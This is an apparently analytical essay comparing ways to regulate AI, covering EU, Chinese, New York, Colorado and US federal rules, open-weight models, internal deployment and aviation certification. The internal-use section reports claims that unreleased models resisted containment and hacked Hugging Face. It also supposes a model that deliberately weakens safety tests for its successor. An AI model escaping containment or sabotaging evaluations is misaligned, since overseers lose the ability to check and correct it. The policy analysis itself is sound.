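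But the permits relied heavily on what Cruise told the state. The DMV reviewed companies' certifications and did not give the cars its own driving test. The pull-over was a normal response to a minor collision and became dangerous only because a person was under the car. Testers could have missed that combination, so honest reports from the road mattered at least as much as the original permit.

### High-risk uses in the EU

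The EU's AI Act covers far more uses than California's driverless-car rules but requires much less official permission. It lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and machinery, can also be high-risk.

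A company that sells credit-scoring software to banks, for example, must manage the software's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make the software record events automatically, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company then checks the software against these requirements in a "conformity assessment". Companies do this themselves for most listed uses, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the software in an EU database.

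The bank's separate duties are to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the software, because credit scoring can shut them out of essential services. Neither company normally needs official approval first, so the system resembles a general permit, with inspectors who can intervene later.

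Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute much of the difficulty to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems. Regulating by use predictably leads to such delays, because somebody has to work out what each requirement means for each use. The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, for example, has to mean something different for an exam-marking system than for a border-control system.

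A use on the list isn't always high-risk. A provider can conclude that its system falls outside the rules because it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts job applications by date. But the provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show this to the authorities if they ask, and register the system anyway. The European Union simplified this registration in 2026 but kept it because it considered registration crucial for market surveillance. The authorities therefore have a list of companies that claimed the exemption and can check whether their reasoning is sound.

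### Filing chatbots in China

China requires providers to file generative AI services that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice this covers most chatbots and image generators open to the public. It doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The system grew out of a 2022 rule for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a social network. According to ChinaTalk, a provider had to submit its name, the type of algorithm, its area of application and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The provider of a generative product must now file the algorithm with the central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the generative service with the regulator's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

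The second filing takes much more work. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, lists the documents a provider needs, including:

- the service agreement for users
- the rules that staff followed when they labelled training data
- at least 10,000 keywords for filtering
- at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 safety risks
- at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it shouldn't

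Officials can judge the service against the 2024 technical standard whose pass marks for refusals were given earlier. The standard covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. AGORA provides a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

Companies have treated "filing" as an approval, though the word suggests registration. Baidu, for example, waited for clearance before opening its Ernie chatbot to the general public in August 2023. An app that only connects to a model someone else has filed can go through a lighter procedure, registration with the local office. It must then display the model's name and filing number.

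| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the first two totals, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives the figures for 2025. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) has the latest figures. Regulators completed 133 filings in September and October, including three for AI that runs on a phone and one for a service that imitates a human companion.

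These totals show that a government can process more than a thousand filings, but not what share of services has filed. Between April and July 2026, Chinese regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign targeted unlabelled AI-generated content and poisoned training data as well as failure to file, so the number of unfiled services could be much smaller. Xinhua also reports that Huawei's app store now checks for a filing. Relying on the store to check is much easier for officials than finding every small developer themselves.

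### New York City's hiring law

Hiring software is a harder case for use-based rules because so many employers use it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such software without the city's permission, but it must have an independent auditor test the software each year for bias by race and sex, and it must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

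Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the Data & Society Research Institute wanted to know whether the law was useful to job seekers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. For their study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

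Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, and those that decide it is exempt don't have to tell anyone, so the missing audits don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The 18 that published an audit could be anywhere from 4.6% of the employers using covered software, if all 391 used it, to 100%, if no others did. Neither the investigators nor job applicants could tell where in that range the true figure lay. Under the EU's approach, a provider that claimed an exemption for its hiring software would at least appear in a database.

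An audit by the New York State Comptroller later suggested that violations were going unnoticed. It covered the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and was published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The city's consumer agency had found one problem among 32 companies, but the state's auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

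Higher fines alone probably wouldn't fix this. RiskTemplate puts the penalty at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to about $550,000. That is enough to deter most employers if they expect to get caught. But an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected them, so the city can't rely on complaints to find violators.

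### What counts as a decision?

New York City's law lets many employers decide that it doesn't apply to them. Texas's HB 1709, by contrast, risked applying too widely. It might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement on social media. The platform's software chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it can't apply, so the software arguably affects their access to a job. By the same logic, a landlord might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a flat.

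A rule about "high-risk uses" can cover more businesses than a rule about frontier models, because almost every employer advertises jobs, while only a dozen or so companies may train models above 10^26 FLOP. Texas did not pass HB 1709, but in June 2025 it enacted a narrower law, HB 149, which mainly prohibits developing or using AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as self-harm or unlawful discrimination.

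Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before its main duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the state dropped many of the original procedures, including required impact assessments.

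Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the result. The law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and advertising, so a job advertisement on social media wouldn't be covered.

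A business must tell people before it uses covered technology. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the technology's role. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, and must look at the relevant evidence and not default to the software's recommendation. Developers must tell their business customers about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

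The new definition still leaves awkward cases. If software ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the law clearly applies. If the software only summarises the applications, without any score or recommendation, the employer is probably exempt. But a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could keep them from getting the job, just as a low ranking could.

General-purpose chatbots are separately exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their acceptable-use policies forbid that use. This is fair to developers, who can't watch every customer. But a small landlord who ignored the policy and asked a chatbot to choose between tenants might be very hard to find.

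Colorado also defers to existing regulators, much as supporters of use-based rules recommend. A lender that sends the notices required by federal credit law doesn't need to send separate ones if the federal notices contain the same information. The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and applies only partly to insurers and health-care providers.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually first give a business 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. The legislature provided $46,190 for the financial year that began in July 2026, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post, or roughly 800 hours a year. If each investigation took 20 hours, that would be enough for about 40 a year, in a state with hundreds of thousands of businesses. The attorney general can also assign existing staff, but Colorado seems likely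 to repeat New York City's experience unless it spends more.

### Dangers that users can't see

Colorado requires developers to tell businesses that use their models about the limitations they know of. Those businesses may be unable to discover or fix the others. Suppose training leaves a model with a tendency to insert a security hole into one program in every 10,000 it writes. A customer who asks for 100 programs has about a 1% chance of getting a bad one. Across 1,000 such customers, about ten programs would have the hole, and each affected customer would probably mistake it for an ordinary bug. The developer is much better placed to see the pattern, and only someone who controls the model can retrain it.

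A witness made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony that openparliament.ca reproduces. The witness said nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so trying to control its most extreme risks one use at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". The witness thought this applied only to some risks and wanted governments to address both models and uses.

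The usual argument for regulating deployments is that regulators who look only at the model can't see the context in which it is used. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying an AI system before release would mean anticipating every tool it might use and every setting it might work in, including tools that didn't exist when the regulator tested it. The essay proposes evaluating systems continuously in the real world, much as governments oversee driving or medical practice. The Cruise accident supports this proposal, since the fault became obvious only on a real street.

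The two arguments concern different dangers, so a government can accept both. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) doesn't treat company-based rules as a replacement for all other rules. It leaves aside narrow systems that perform a specific task, the kind best suited to use-based rules.

The Digital Omnibus combines the two approaches in a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Developers may not market a system for that purpose, or one that will foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards, but the ban does not stop them from building models that can make it. A business that uses the system for something else does not violate the ban, even if the developer's safeguards are inadequate. Developers must also respond when people get around the safeguards,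 but what they have to do depends partly on how they released the system, because a company can't update weights that people have already downloaded.

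## Open weights and internal use as hard cases

A rule on releasing models works best if the developer keeps running the model on its own servers afterwards. It works less well when a developer publishes its model's weights, because nobody controls the copies, or when a developer keeps its strongest model for its own staff, because it never releases that model.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

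In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag closed ones by finding the first public closed model to match each open one on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

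How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, against 171 for the two best closed models, and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

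Open models may also look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If Anthropic had held Claude Fable 5.1 for as long, Kimi would be about nine months behind the date when a model first reached that level of capability.

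### Will the gap close?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that differences in capability will eventually become small. They compare a leading developer, whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). Each model's loss follows a scaling law:

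**L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

Here *C* is training compute and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the remaining loss. If both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations, the formula gives these results:

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
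| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks even though the leader spends far more. Under an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years. People who only want to run a model catch up sooner, because the price of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year, according to the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use.

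The paper's real-world evidence is mixed. The best cheap models were catching up with the best models overall on one benchmark, but with parameter counts as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

A small gap in loss can also hide a large gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out, for example, that a model that learns the rules of arithmetic may barely improve its overall loss, because very little ordinary text depends on arithmetic. Their analysis also assumes that everyone gets new algorithms at the same time, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

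Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn, so a scaling law for predicting a fixed body of text may not apply. In contests such as those between attackers and defenders, a slight advantage can also decide who wins. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also keep a lead by training directly on their users' feedback, most of which the publisher of a downloadable model never sees.

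The frontier will probably stay distinct for some time. Even so, a capability dangerous enough to keep from the public today may appear in a downloadable model in about half a year, however far the leaders have moved on by then. A persistent lead does give defenders better tools than most attackers have. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They suggest that governments would then need far more monitoring or new targets for regulation, such as data and algorithms.

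### What open weights offer

Restricting open weights would have real drawbacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its work, and no developer or government can switch the model off overnight, as happened to users of Fable 5. Outside researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety research.

Open models are often cheaper too. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Such prices could let a small charity test its own defences, but they also make attacks cheaper.

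Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor how people use them, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Refusals also offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Even if a model refuses, people with the weights can often train it to stop.

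### Before the weights are public

An approval system has full power over a model until its developer publishes the weights, and almost none afterwards. Officials would therefore have to judge how the model behaves with its refusals removed, and allow for better tools that people might connect to it later. This test is stricter than a hosted model needs, but approving a release of weights is also much harder to reverse.

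Two Chinese developers have shown that delaying the release of a model's weights is practical. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai decided to release GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A law could require a similar delay for every powerful open model, so that problems could appear while the developer could still switch the model off. However, some dangerous uses take more than two weeks to discover.

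National borders are a bigger obstacle. The best open-weight models come from China, and an American refusal to approve one wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing it. Rules for companies also stop at the border. They could make an American developer evaluate a model and secure its weights before release, but a penalty after release would affect only what the company does next.

Compute thresholds can miss even large domestic models. The threshold in California's and New York's laws is 10^26 operations. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. To reach the threshold in pretraining, Amazon would have had to use about 300 trillion tokens, 19 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Ergo performs about as well as the best public model of six months ago, but it is probably below the threshold unless reinforcement learning added an enormous amount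 of compute.

### After people have downloaded them

Large models still need more hardware than most people own. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Korean news report *키미 K3.1 프로…* (송, 2026). At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Many users will therefore rely on a hosting company, and a government could require large hosts to identify customers, look for misuse and close accounts. Ansari notes that such controls can still work after a model is fine-tuned because they aren't inside the model.

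Hosting rules would catch careless criminals and those who need a lot of computing power. But a determined group could run the model privately on three ordinary eight-chip servers. Those 24 chips are about 3% of the number of H100s that triggers the November export rule. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

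Rules on use work just as well when the weights are open, as long as the user is a business that officials can find. A bank that uses a downloaded model to refuse loans has the same duties as one that rents a closed model. But the law can only punish criminals for misuse after it happens.

Society can also make misuse less damaging. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US and four allies, issued a similar warning in June. Delivering security fixes faster would help. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that, for roughly $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Closing that gap would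 protect users from such attacks whichever model was used, including models no regulator knows about.

It is still unclear how much harm open models have done. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April, because little seemed to change after GLM-5.3 reached a similar level. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, called "Black October", had since followed. Lambert largely kept to the argument but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Disclosures can increase because either defenders or attackers are finding more flaws, so a few weeks of them can't settle the question.

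### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

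OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had disadvantages. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

It is hard to know how serious the loss of control is, because the sources were anonymous and outsiders can't test the models. There is better evidence that the models are powerful. Mills says that an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

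Requiring approval before release has no effect on a model that the company never asks to release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to write much of the training code for a successor, and submits only the successor for approval in September. The regulator would first see the successor after eight months of work by a model that nobody outside the company had examined. If the first model had deliberately weakened the safety tests, an unsafe successor might pass them. A strict approval requirement could make internal use without outside review more likely, since a company that can't sell a model can still use it for research.

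### How far the law reaches internal use

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. According to a California Assembly analysis, its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a large developer's framework must address the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

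The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The summaries are confidential and, according to Plural Policy's digest, exempt from the state's public-records law. The developer must publish a report on a new model only before giving outsiders access, so a purely internal model never needs one. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous internal model from the company's own account, but perhaps months after the company starts using it, and these provisions give the state no power to stop it.

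Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It can also apply if people in the EU use the system's output. The European Commission's guidelines list some internal uses as examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market.

However, the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use unless the research exemption applies. On that reading, the Act would probably cover a developer that used an internal model to screen job applicants in Dublin, but it might not cover one that used a model only for AI research in San Francisco,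 even though the research use may be more dangerous.

The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and their reports must describe how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models. But those reports are due around the time of release, so they may come too late for a model already in internal use, or never come if the model isn't released.

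Controls on compute can reveal a large training run even if the company never releases the model. They reveal little about what the finished model does, because a cluster running AI research looks much like one serving customers. Rules on the company address the risks of internal use most directly, especially if inspectors or embedded evaluators can see internal logs and test unreleased models. Rules on models could also cover internal use, but only if the company had to meet them before first using a model internally, instead of before releasing it.

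| Rule applies to | Downloadable model, some months behind | Strong model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | A licensed person can refuse to publish the weights; nobody can vet users afterwards | A licensed person can refuse unsupervised use, if the law reserves that decision for them |
| Company | Can require tests and security before release, but foreign developers may be out of reach | Best coverage, since duties can begin during development; depends on honest reports or inspectors |
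| Compute | Finds very large training runs, but can miss efficient models and private copies | Finds the training run, but not what the model does later |
| Model | Can block release by a domestic developer; almost no power once the weights are public | No effect if the gate is release; can block use if the gate is first internal use |
| Deployment | Covers hosting companies and known businesses; criminals face punishment only afterwards | Can cover uses such as hiring, but usually misses AI research |

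## Combining points of control in one regime

No single rule works well for both downloadable models and models that stay inside a company, so a government concerned about both will probably need several. Civil aviation regulators have combined several rules for decades.

### Four certificates for one flight

Before an American airline can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify the aircraft's design, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilots.

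| What the FAA certifies | What it checks | An accident caused by this kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analyses and test flights show that the design meets safety standards | Metal fatigue broke up two British Comet jets in 1954 |
| Individual aircraft | It matches the approved design and is safe to fly | A panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines jet in 2024 because four bolts were missing |
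| Airline | Its management, maintenance and training are adequate | An Alaska Airlines jet crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after workers greased a part in the tail too rarely |
| Pilot | Skill, experience, health and, for large aircraft, training on that type | A Colgan Air captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning in 2009, and 50 people died |

A skilled pilot can't see missing bolts behind a cabin wall, and a good design won't keep a plane safe if the airline neglects maintenance. If an accident reveals a flaw in one aircraft, the FAA can also issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that type of aircraft to fix the flaw or stop flying.

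### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some Boeing employees approve some of the work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees and has chosen them since 2009. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House committee later made public, 39% of respondents reported that they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. Its MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived those officials,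 and the pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

The pilots and airlines flying the Boeing 737 MAX were certified, but this offered little protection because the pilots' training depended on what Boeing had told the FAA. Four independent checks that each miss one serious flaw in ten would together miss only one in 10,000, but they could miss one in ten if they all relied on the same false information. An AI regime would have this weakness if company inspectors, model evaluators and hospital regulators all relied on the developer's own test results.

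Ending delegation doesn't prevent every safety failure. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new 737 MAX, so the agency's own staff cleared the jet that lost a panel in 2024.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three systems for overseeing frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under each one, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

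| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties at higher revenue and spending (July text) | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model |
| Duty-holder | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluator | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government staff inside the company |
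| Gate | None in advance, but the government can issue emergency orders | Approval before release | Testing before deployment, with a power to block release |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers, and their revenue and AI spending to determine how much they must do. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies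 in this top group.

The bill applies its revenue and spending tests every month, so a fast-growing company would soon face the stricter rules, whereas under SB 53 it might have until the next January. But the regulator could raise the thresholds and not lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The July text defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it could help a company split its spending to stay below a threshold.

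The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is difficult to judge for a general-purpose model, and a very useful model could pass despite a substantial risk. The verifier has some reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

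FRONTIER would not require approval before a model's release, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Anthropic had none of these procedural protections in June.

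Trahan has since revised the bill. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two.

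Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would turn the government's de facto licensing into law. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July only after the administration approved it, according to the Center for American Progress. If the agency never replied, a developer covered by MONITOR would have to wait, whereas under FRONTIER it could go ahead.

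The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its sponsors published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal and external deployment, so a developer couldn't avoid review by keeping its best model for its own research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections.

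SAFE goes furthest in regulating the speed of development. Under it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs would become less effective over time, as compute thresholds do. If companies could at most double their training compute each year, and algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, the effect would be the same as increasing compute fivefold each year with no new algorithms.

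Most of SAFE's measures would start after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. By then, the largest training runs would use about 11 times as much compute as when the bill passed, assuming the fivefold annual growth cited earlier.

### Who should do the testing?

Policy Gradients favours FRONTIER's private verifiers because they can draw on the industry's expertise and change their methods without new legislation. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the market would be very small. A verifier that earned equal fees from each of the five largest developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and a verifier with fewer clients would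 lose more.

Under a plan by OpenAI, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Commenting on this plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with about five frontier companies, the government might do the tests faster and more independently. That depends on whether it hires enough people. Suppose CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and companies submitted 20. Under OpenAI's plan, eight would be released without a finished evaluation. Under an approval rule like MONITOR's, the backlog would grow by eight a year.

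*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates many new duties but provides very little for the office that would administer them, including for staffing.

### Amodei's and Cantwell's plans

Dario Amodei combines similar measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It would also restrict internal use by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to test for signs that the model would sabotage its successor, and the delay would achieve little without such tests.

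Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft the same day that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits can compensate victims whom evaluators failed to protect, but victims can't recover more than the developer and its insurers can pay.

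### What several layers cost

A federal law that left state laws in place would add to the duties AEI describes in California, New York and Illinois. A company might then have to report one break-in to four governments on different deadlines. FRONTIER's July text would have let state attorneys general receive the federal reports. Congress could keep that arrangement without overriding state law, and states could accept the federal form instead of their own.

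Several regulators can also leave a gap that each expects another to fill. The FAA lost track of MCAS between two groups of its own staff. Commerce and a bank regulator could likewise miss the risk that an AI agent might move customers' money without permission, if each assumed that the other had checked for it.

Fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $30 million a year, a developer that spent $1 billion over three years would pay 9% of its annual budget, while one that spent $10 billion would pay 0.9%. Limits on how fast capability may grow can also protect the leader. Suppose two companies score 100 and 120 on a capability measure, and each improves by the maximum allowed, 10% a year. After five years they will score about 161 and 193, widening the gap from 20 points to 32. A fixed ceiling on capability would at least let the smaller company catch up.

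David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. Aviation shows the concern is serious. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start major airlines and granted none.

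Congress ended these controls in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. A government can therefore require safety permits without limiting the number of competitors. Supporters of AI regulation can also reply that the strictest duties in FRONTIER would apply to only about five companies, including the ones Sacks accuses of seeking protection.

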